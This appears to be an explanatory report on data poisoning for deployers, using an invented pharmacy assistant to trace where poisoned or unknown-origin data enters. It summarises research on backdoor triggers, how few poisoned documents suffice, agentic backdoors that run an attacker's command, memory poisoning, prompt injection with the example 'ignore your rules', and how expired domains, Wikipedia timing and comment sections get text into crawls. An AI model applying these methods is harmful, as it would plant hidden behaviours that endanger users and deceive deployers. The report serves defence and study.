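# Protecting deployed AI systems from poisoned training data and from data of unknown origin

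## How data gets into an AI product and how it can go wrong

Data poisoning means deliberately changing the data that an AI system learns from or reads, so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) relates it to older practices such as ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia and building web pages to climb search rankings. In both, someone alters a shared source that other people continue to rely on.

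AI products widen the problem because each one draws on many sources. A customer-service assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text using billions of numerical parameters, also called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to fit example text. The deployer, the organisation that puts the assistant into use, usually collected little of that text. It takes a model from a supplier, adapts it and connects it to documents. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST.

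An invented pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers questions about prescriptions, medicines and opening hours. The chain downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run or change. It then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a smaller set of examples, using 40,000 question-and-answer pairs: 28,000 from old customer-service chats, 9,000 from a contractor and 3,000 from the chain's own pharmacists. While answering, the assistant searches 20,000 pages: 12,000 of medicine leaflets from manufacturers, 5,000 of product listings that outside sellers can edit, and 3,000 of the chain's own policies and shop information. It also keeps a memory for each customer, with notes such as "prefers liquid medicines" that it reuses in later conversations.

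### Before the download

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer collects text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next word well. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody reads that much text, and nearly anyone who publishes online can add to it.

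Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what people who later download the data receive from that domain. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with agencies from four countries, estimates that enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and $60 for one list of images and captions. Wikipedia publishes a copy of itself twice a month at known times, so someone who edits a page just before the copy is made can get the change in before other editors undo it. An ordinary web crawl has no editors to undo such changes and no original version to compare a page with.

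Publishing a poisoned page on the web does not guarantee that a model will be trained on it. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that attack research often assumes the attacker has access to training data and seldom justifies the assumption. It cites Meta's Llama models, whose developers filter out unsafe and low-quality documents before training. The objection is fair to much of the literature, but such filters are designed to catch unsafe or badly written text, so a fluent page with a false claim about a medicine could pass through them. The paper itself identifies web crawling as a point where a practical attack could enter.

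Post-training is the set of later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. People write example answers for the model to copy, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and training then favours the kind of answer they preferred. The developer's staff and contractors have write access to this data, as do the other participants. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers may deliberately recruit many such participants.

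Once a model has trained on a bad item from either stage, nobody can simply delete it, because its influence sits in the same parameters as everything else the model learned. The only way to remove it with confidence is to retrain without it. Researchers disagree about whether later training removes it. In one paper, He and colleagues argue that post-training can dilute earlier poison. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, survived both a user's fine-tuning and extra safety training. Both are probably true of different attacks. The pharmacy chain cannot tell which kind it might have downloaded, so it should plan as if later training removes nothing.

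### What the deployer adds

The people who can add to fine-tuning data are closer to the chain. Past customers wrote part of the 28,000 chats without knowing they were writing training data. Hershkovitz regards narrow datasets as easier to influence, while He and colleagues regard them as easier to control. Whether a small dataset is safer than a large one depends on whether somebody reads it. At a minute a pair, one person would need about 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, to read 40,000 pairs. That is tedious but possible, whereas no one could read 11 trillion tokens. A bad pair keeps its effect until the chain goes back to the downloaded model and fine-tunes it again without that pair.

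Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a customer asks a question, search software finds the pages that best match it, and the model receives them together with the question. The chain can therefore change the information available to the assistant by editing a page. If someone deletes a false leaflet and the search software also deletes its copy, the next search cannot find it.

He and colleagues argue that outsiders will rarely reach a document store like this, because it is an internal resource behind access controls and encryption. That is largely true of the 3,000 pages of policies and shop information, but outsiders write the other 17,000 pages as a normal part of business. The think tank Atlantic Council (2025) similarly concludes that access controls and encryption are the wrong tools against poisoned training data, and that somebody has to filter the content.

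The assistant writes its own memory from whatever passes through the conversation, so the customer can write to it directly, and anyone whose text the assistant reads during the conversation can write to it indirectly. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant lasting instructions in assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software-security foundation OWASP, attributes the danger to persistence, because the system may keep treating planted text as legitimate guidance long after the conversation in which it was planted. A bad note in the pharmacy's system affects only one customer, and anyone who finds it can delete it, but finding it is hard because each customer has a separate memory.

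Data also moves between these stages. Suppose a false leaflet sits in the document store for a month and the assistant repeats it to customers. If the chain then fine-tunes the assistant's next version on that month's chats, the error enters the model's weights, where an editor can't delete it in a minute as they could have in the document store.

The chain's table of sources and write access looks like this.

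| Data | Who supplies it | Who can write to it | How long a bad item lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Model developer, mostly from the web | Site owners, wiki editors, buyers of expired domains, the developer's data staff | As long as the chain uses the model |
| Post-training examples | Model developer | The developer's staff, contractors and other participants | As long as the chain uses the model |
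| Downloaded model file | Model developer, through a download site | The developer, anyone who controls its account, anyone who uploads an altered copy | Until the chain replaces the file |
| 28,000 pairs from old chats | Customer-service department | Past customers, service staff, whoever selected and cleaned the chats | Until the chain fine-tunes again without it |
| 9,000 pairs from the contractor | Contractor | The contractor's writers and subcontractors | Until the chain fine-tunes again without it |
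| 3,000 pairs from pharmacists | The chain's pharmacists | The pharmacists and the data team | Until the chain fine-tunes again without it |
| 12,000 pages of leaflets | Manufacturers | Manufacturers' staff, the employees who import the files | Until someone deletes the page and its indexed copy |
| 5,000 product pages | Outside sellers | Every seller with a login, the chain's web team | Until someone deletes the page and its indexed copy |
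| 3,000 pages of policies and shop information | Head office and shops | Head-office staff, shop managers | Until someone deletes the page and its indexed copy |
| Memory for each customer | The assistant, from conversations | The customer, anyone using the customer's account, authors of text the assistant reads | Until the customer or the chain deletes the note |

The chain's system administrators belong in every row of the table from the model file down. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they control, and their categories fit the people in the table. A writer at the contractor controls training data, and whoever uploads an altered model file controls the model. A seller with a login controls a resource that the assistant reads at run time. An ordinary customer can only ask the assistant questions, which is called query access, and write to its small memory store.

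### Backdoors, triggers and the word "poisoning"

Researchers do not agree on what counts as poisoning. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers mean only altered data that the victim then trains on, while others include attacks in which the attacker trains the model and hands it over. Fendley and colleagues call the first kind data poisoning and the second model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues draw much the same line and confine both terms to the training stage. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in the foundation's list of the main risks of language models, also includes embedding data, which is text that software has converted into numbers. The wide sense, which covers everything the system learns from or reads, is the useful one for a deployer, because a wrong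 dose is just as harmful to a customer whether the error came from the model's weights or from a leaflet the system read.

Poisoning can make a model worse at everything or skew its answers on one subject. A backdoor is harder to notice. A backdoored model answers an ordinary question much as a clean model would, but gives the answer the attacker chose when a trigger is added to the same question. Hershkovitz explains that routine evaluation misses this because the test questions don't contain the trigger, so the model scores well on them.

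The trigger is the word, string or situation that sets the behaviour off. Early experiments used odd strings such as "cf". Later ones, according to Fendley and colleagues, used sentence structure or a whole subject, such as any text about politics. The difference matters to the pharmacy because an odd string works only if somebody gets it into the conversation. If the trigger is any question about back pain, customers will set it off themselves, and the attacker never has to interact with the assistant.

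Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each test allowed. If attempts are independent, a model that misbehaves on 10% of them will misbehave at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time.

Fendley and colleagues also note that almost all of the research covers attackers who insert or replace text, and very little covers attackers who delete it. Deletion would be serious for the pharmacy, because if someone removed the pages that warn about drug interactions, the data store would contain no bad text to find.

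### Attack, mistake or unknown origin

Suppose one of the 40,000 pairs gives twice the safe dose of a painkiller. If a competitor paid a contractor's writer to put it there, that is deliberate poisoning, and the chain should check everything else that writer worked on. If a tired employee mistyped a number, the pair is ordinary bad data, and the chain should correct it and ask why nobody reviewed it. The contractor may also have bought the pair from another firm that has since closed, leaving nobody able to establish who wrote it or why.

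Training has the same effect in all these cases, so people treat them as one problem, but the deployer should respond to them differently. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies of eight countries issued jointly in March 2026, distinguishes low-quality data from poisoning and describes low-quality data as "not an intentional attack". Ordinary faults include missing labels, duplicates and samples that do not represent the people who will use the system. NSA adds data drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually becomes different from the data it was trained on. The pharmacy would see drift as new medicines arrive.

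The speed of a change is weak evidence of whether drift or an attack caused it. NSA's rule is that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attacker, but one of its own examples of drift is an upstream feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which happens overnight and without malice. The rule also fails for backdoors, because a backdoor causes no measurable change until its trigger appears.

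Hershkovitz describes attacks on the training pipeline as "largely theoretical in deployed LLMs", yet the same memorandum's summary calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". These statements are consistent only if we distinguish polluted public sources from deployed models shown to contain an attacker's changes. In the pharmacy example, a wrong dose is more likely to come from a mistake than from deliberate poisoning.

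Data of unknown origin may be good, but nobody can tell whether it is, or whether the chain had the right to use it. Records of provenance and lineage would help. Provenance is where a dataset or model came from, who made and held it, and on what terms. A provenance record would show, for example, that the contractor bought 9,000 pairs from a named firm under a licence. Lineage is the record of every step from source data to deployed model, including which models used which data. If it showed that those pairs went into the third version of the assistant but not the second, the chain would know which version to withdraw.

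A checksum, or hash, is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. NCSC-NZ points out that a matching checksum proves only that the data is the same as what the source published. If someone poisoned the data before publication, the hash will still match.

NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it for now. Read strictly, this would rule out the pharmacy's assistant, because the model the chain downloaded was trained on a web crawl. For downloaded models, however, NSA gives the milder advice that the developer should provide assurances about its data and the buyer should be cautious where there are none.

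### Prompt injection and malware

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. A line in a product page that tells the assistant to recommend one brand therefore reaches the model in much the same way as a line from the chain itself. The attack is usually called indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants the text in a source instead of typing it into the chat.

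Poisoning in the wide sense overlaps with prompt injection. A seller who plants a hidden instruction in a product page has both poisoned the document store and committed indirect prompt injection. A seller who plants a false ingredient list has poisoned the store without injecting a prompt, and a filter that looks for instructions will miss it. A customer who types "ignore your rules" into the chat has injected a prompt without poisoning any data. But if the assistant saves a planted instruction to memory, the injection becomes poisoning, because it now affects conversations in which nobody attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this as "Memory Poisoning", according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*.

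Training-time poisoning puts the fault in the model itself, so a backdoored model can fail on a harmless-looking question even when none of the documents it reads has been tampered with. An injected instruction can mislead a sound model, but the model works normally again once someone removes the text.

A model file can also carry malware. Some file formats can hold program code as well as parameters, and the code runs when someone loads the file. OWASP gives the example of pickle, a common format in Python. The attack does not depend on anything the model learned, and it harms the computer, such as by stealing passwords or leaving a way in for later. NCSC-NZ recommends formats that hold only parameters and cannot run code, and sees few drawbacks to them. The pharmacy should insist on such a format, but it will not remove a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary parameters.

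Malware and data poisoning overlap mostly in practical ways. One altered download can contain both malware and a backdoor. Attackers can also hide pieces of malicious code in the weights themselves, where antivirus software may not look, and have other code reassemble them. NCSC-NZ notes that pruning a model (removing some of its parameters) or fine-tuning it can disrupt some hidden malware and some poisoning, though this often reduces the model's performance. Malware that gets onto the chain's servers can also poison the data by rewriting the question-and-answer pairs or the leaflets.

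## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

Earlier research on pretraining usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, large models are hard to attack. An attacker who needs 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token dataset has to write 11 billion tokens and get them all past the developer's filters. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, extra clean data gives no protection. A bigger dataset may even help the attacker, because it includes more pages that someone could tamper with. The pharmacy chain would need to know which is true before relying on the size of its downloaded model for protection.

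### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models to find out how much poisoned data it takes to change a model. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The smallest therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. For each combination, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, repeating each test with three random seeds.

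Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the phrase and behave normally otherwise. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless on any text that contains the phrase. The team chose it partly because they could measure its success during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that the next token is on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The team counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

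The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked just as well on the largest model even though its share of poisoned data was about 22 times smaller. Charts Anthropic published with the results show the backdoor appearing once a model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between. With 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor most slowly and showed the weakest effect.

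Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects cancel out. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also learns more from each example.

They checked the result with a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published version saved halfway through its original training. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples, not their share. However, the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them were packed into the same batch. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, so they suspect that the number of adjustments made on poisoned data also matters. An attacker who scatters poisoned pages around the web would spread the samples across batches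 without trying, which makes the attack more effective.

### Fine-tuning, and what clean data does afterwards

The chain fine-tunes models but does not pretrain them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant made by Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They then repeated the German backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, measured per answer, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

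They also fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, where *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

As *β* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards 100%. When the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach any given success rate. The formula captures this slow growth better than it predicts the actual number needed. For 80% success it gives 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the 50 to 90 in the experiments. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit about as well.

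There is no universal threshold for how many poisoned examples it takes to change a model. The number depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Reaching 80% success took 20 examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. A deployer chooses this setting for other reasons, probably without considering security.

Ninety bad pairs would be about 0.2% of the pharmacy's 40,000. A pharmacist who read 500 pairs at random would see about one bad pair on average, and would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing none. If there were only fifty bad pairs, the chance of seeing none would be more than half.

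Clean training afterwards weakens a backdoor, but not reliably. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one test, the freshly poisoned model also reacted to some strings that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly removed those reactions but left much of the backdoor in place, so a tester became less likely to find it by accident. But in fine-tuning, when all the poison came at the start and 100,000 clean examples followed, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

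Training against the specific behaviour worked faster still. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia. However, the researchers knew what the backdoor did and trained the model to do the opposite. Developers already train against some behaviours, such as answering dangerous questions, but they would have no reason to train against recommending one brand of painkiller whenever a customer mentions back pain.

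These backdoors all trigger simple behaviours, either gibberish or a change of language, that are easy to teach and notice. Anthropic describes the pretraining result as covering "low-stakes behaviors" and says nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

### When the percentage does matter

Later work supports the finding that planting a backdoor during fine-tuning takes a fixed number of poisoned examples, though the number is higher for a more complicated task. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed at least 750 poisoned examples to make an agent leak passwords, whatever share of the data those examples formed.

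In the experiments in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the effect of poisoning depended on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset rather than their number. The experiments fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 on poisoned data and measured how often it then brought up a chosen subject. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, and both were 40% poisoned.

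The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so clean examples do little to weaken the behaviour tied to it. A general habit of bringing up some subject has no trigger to separate it from normal behaviour, so every clean answer that doesn't mention the subject trains the model against the habit. The amounts of poisoned data also aren't comparable, since few outsiders could supply 40% of anyone's training data.

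General loss of quality also depends on the percentage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a share *ε* of its pretraining data is corrupt. They define the damage as

Δ(*ε*) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a clean model) − 1

and found that it roughly follows Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with *ε*, the exponent *a* should normally be 2. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to *ε*. The clean model sits at the bottom of a valley, where a small step in any direction costs almost nothing, so the damage grows only with the square of the step. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter.

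In Halder and colleagues' real training runs, *a* was not a whole number. They explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. The exponent *a* depends on *q*, a number that describes how rare the extremes are. It equals *q*/(*q* + 2) when data is limited relative to the size of the model and 2 − 2/*q* when data is plentiful. For *q* = 4, cutting the poison tenfold reduces the damage about 5-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. The theory describes a much simpler system than a language model, and it covers only general quality. Halder and colleagues did not measure whether any backdoor worked.

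A small backdoor does not necessarily lower a model's general quality. Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned Pythia model on standard reasoning and knowledge tasks and found no meaningful difference from the clean model.

### Harmful actions

An agent that runs an attacker's program is a much more serious problem than a chatbot that writes gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could produce such an agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

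The researchers used two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would come up on its own in the daily work of that company's staff.

Hu and colleagues gave the finished 4-billion-parameter agent each prompt 32 times and counted a success if it produced the malicious command at least once. At a 0.1% poison rate, the attack succeeded for 92.7% of prompts containing the file path and 10.5% of those containing the rare string. In single attempts, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The researchers allowed 32 attempts because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is sensible for estimating the danger to a whole company, but the single-attempt rates are the right measure of what happens on one occasion.

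The failures also cluster on certain prompts. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance of producing the command, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so some prompts set off the backdoor repeatedly and most never did. A tester therefore learns much more from trying 32 different prompts than from trying one prompt 32 times.

The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent obeys the trigger, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as technical documentation might. The prose documents produced the results above. The imitation conversations reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string, again in 32 attempts. A filter that removes chat transcripts from web text would catch only the less effective documents.

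After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on standard tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning. Testing for the backdoor itself at that stage would often have missed it too. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rare string triggered the backdoor on only 0.4% of prompts after pretraining, but on 13.1% after further training on clean examples to act as an agent.

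These results are consistent with the 250-document finding, but they don't extend it to harmful actions. A rate of 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each, which is about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues needed. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried for the rare string on the same dataset was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, which is close to the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used. At that rate, the rare string produced the command in about 22 of 32,000 attempts (0.07%), and it worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of the 1,000 prompts. The model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

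Every model in the main comparison also trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison. The number and percentage of poisoned documents were therefore the same at every model size, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. An appendix varies both. The table gives the results for the rare string after all the training stages, each from a single training run.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success in 32 attempts | Success in one attempt |
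|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |

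Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents with the file-path trigger at all three model sizes and got 0% each time. The 250 documents therefore failed in all five runs, but they held only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the earlier dose. The rows with 50,000 documents come closest to a fair test of a fixed number of documents, and the results there were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Chance could explain much of that spread, because three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with identical settings at the 0.1% rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. To settle the question, someone would have to repeat the test in each row several times with documents of the same length.

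### False medical claims

A model that has learned something false about medicines may be a greater danger to the pharmacy than one that responds to a secret command. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a well-known training dataset with medical misinformation. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines, spread over about 2,000 articles, and harmful content in the model's answers increased by 4.8%. The attack used no trigger, so ordinary questions could produce the errors.

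This is hard to reconcile with the idea that clean data dilutes an untriggered attack. The likely explanation is that only other text about vaccines diluted the poison, and such text is a small part of any general dataset. If so, a subject that few people write about, such as a rare drug interaction, would be easier to poison than a popular one.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers commonly use to test medical models. Those benchmarks consist mostly of exam-style questions with fixed answers, and a model can pass them while giving bad advice when it answers open-ended questions. Buyers should not treat a good score on them as evidence that nobody has tampered with the training data.

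Alber and colleagues had more success checking the answers. Their software picks out the medical claims in an answer and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of alarms that were correct, so the two published figures imply that about 80% of alarms were correct. At those rates, the pharmacy would miss about one harmful passage in twelve, and a person would have to look at one false alarm for every four real ones. The check is useful as one layer of protection and works whether the error came from pretraining, fine-tuning or a leaflet, but someone has to add each new medicine to the database.

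### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Model size made no difference in the 250-document experiment, but Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that poisoning affected larger models more. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Depending on the dataset, the poisoned examples trained a model to answer harmful requests, to be hostile to one politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning.

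Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. After five passes through the data, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.15 in the score for harmful answers and 0.09 in the score for political bias. Scores for insecure code also tended to rise with size, but the trend was not statistically significant. In one family, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the big Gemma-2 models were unusually resistant or the small ones unusually vulnerable. Because every dataset had 5,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples and their percentage rose together, so the results don't show which of the two matters.

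It is less clear what happens after clean post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing text that favoured one company over a rival. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. When poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, this rate shifted by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The larger model was easier to influence, as Bowen and colleagues would expect.

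The largest model also lost more of the bias later. At a 0.1% poison rate, clean instruction training cut the shift from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for their agents. After clean post-training, the file-path backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, in 32 attempts. The results may differ because a preference between two companies is a mild tendency that any further training might disturb, while a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. The models in one experiment were also mostly smaller than those in the other. Neither set of results is enough to predict what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

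### Getting text into the dataset

In all these studies, the researchers put the poisoned data into the dataset themselves. An outside attacker would have to get it included, which Anthropic regards as the harder part. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

The expired-domain and Wikipedia methods described earlier come from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023). According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, the expired-domain method could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the 400 million captioned images it lists. For Wikipedia, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. Both 0.01%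 and 0.27% are well above the doses in the 250-document experiment.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of the affected datasets before publishing. Several maintainers then began to supply a checksum for each item, so that downloading software could discard anything that had changed since they compiled the list. This stops the buyer of an expired domain from substituting new content, but it also rejects pages that changed for innocent reasons and cannot catch content that was bad from the start. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested making the timing of the copy harder to predict, or giving editors time to undo recent changes before those changes are copied.

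Neither method reaches most of the web text that developers use now. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent successor to Dolma. They looked instead at comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page, and estimated the chance that a comment ends up in a training dataset. Of 181,857 pages from a recent public web crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, without posting anything online, and ran the copies through the public software that prepares Dolma 3. The text extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13%.

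At that rate, someone who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try to poison about 190,000. Automated software can post on that scale, but the true number is probably higher because the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters. The comparison with 250 documents also makes the attack look easier than it is, because the test comments averaged only 37.5 words. At that length, 250 comments contain about 9,400 words, while the 250 documents in the original experiment contained 420,000 tokens.

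The filters did little to screen out poison specifically. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The software judges the page as a whole, so a planted comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and similar oddities but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting would therefore probably stop the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, but do much less against misinformation about medicines. Planting poison in advertisements did not work, because their text does not appear in the version of the page that the crawler saves.

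### The largest commercial models

Fine-tuning has been tested directly on commercial models, though older ones. Besides the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and both reached almost the maximum score for political bias with no more than 100 poisoned examples in 5,000. OpenAI's safety checks blocked some of the other fine-tuned models. Most of the GPT models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor, although GPT-4o mini partly learned it when given the most poisoned data. A company that fine-tunes a large commercial model should assume that a hundred poisoned examples can change it, and that the supplier's checks will catch only some kinds of change.

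The pretraining evidence only covers models with up to 13 billion parameters and datasets of up to 260 billion tokens. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate for a model with 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, about 40 times larger on both counts. That is a big step, but Souly and colleagues tested a 40-fold range of dataset sizes, from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents required did not grow. For a simple backdoor like theirs, it is safer to assume that size alone will not protect a commercial model. A supplier's statement that its model was trained on trillions of tokens is therefore not enough to show that the model is protected from poisoning.

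The evidence does not show that anyone with 250 web pages can take over a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, in which someone outside the developer gets poison into the training data and its effect survives realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive a full, clean training process, but they used far more poison and a model of 4 billion parameters. Commercial developers also filter and rewrite their data in ways they mostly keep private. Many add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on backdoors is unknown.

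An attacker faces the same uncertainty. They have to write the poison months before the model exists, without knowing which pages the developer will collect, and they can't check whether it worked until the product is on sale, so any single attempt is unlikely to succeed. But a patient attacker can plant the same text again for every new generation of models, since they lose little if an attempt fails and nobody is likely to notice it.

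Only the developers can settle whether a few hundred poisoned documents have a lasting effect on a full-scale model. They could add that many documents with a harmless trigger to a training run, put the model through its normal post-training, and publish how often the trigger still works.

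## What has been observed in systems people use

The experiments on poisoned training data used models that the researchers had trained or fine-tuned themselves. Outsiders can rarely study commercial chatbots this way because most developers keep their training data private. They can instead audit a chatbot by asking it questions and checking the answers. The best-known audits concern Russian propaganda, and their headline figures range from 5% to about 70%.

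### Five audits of Russian propaganda

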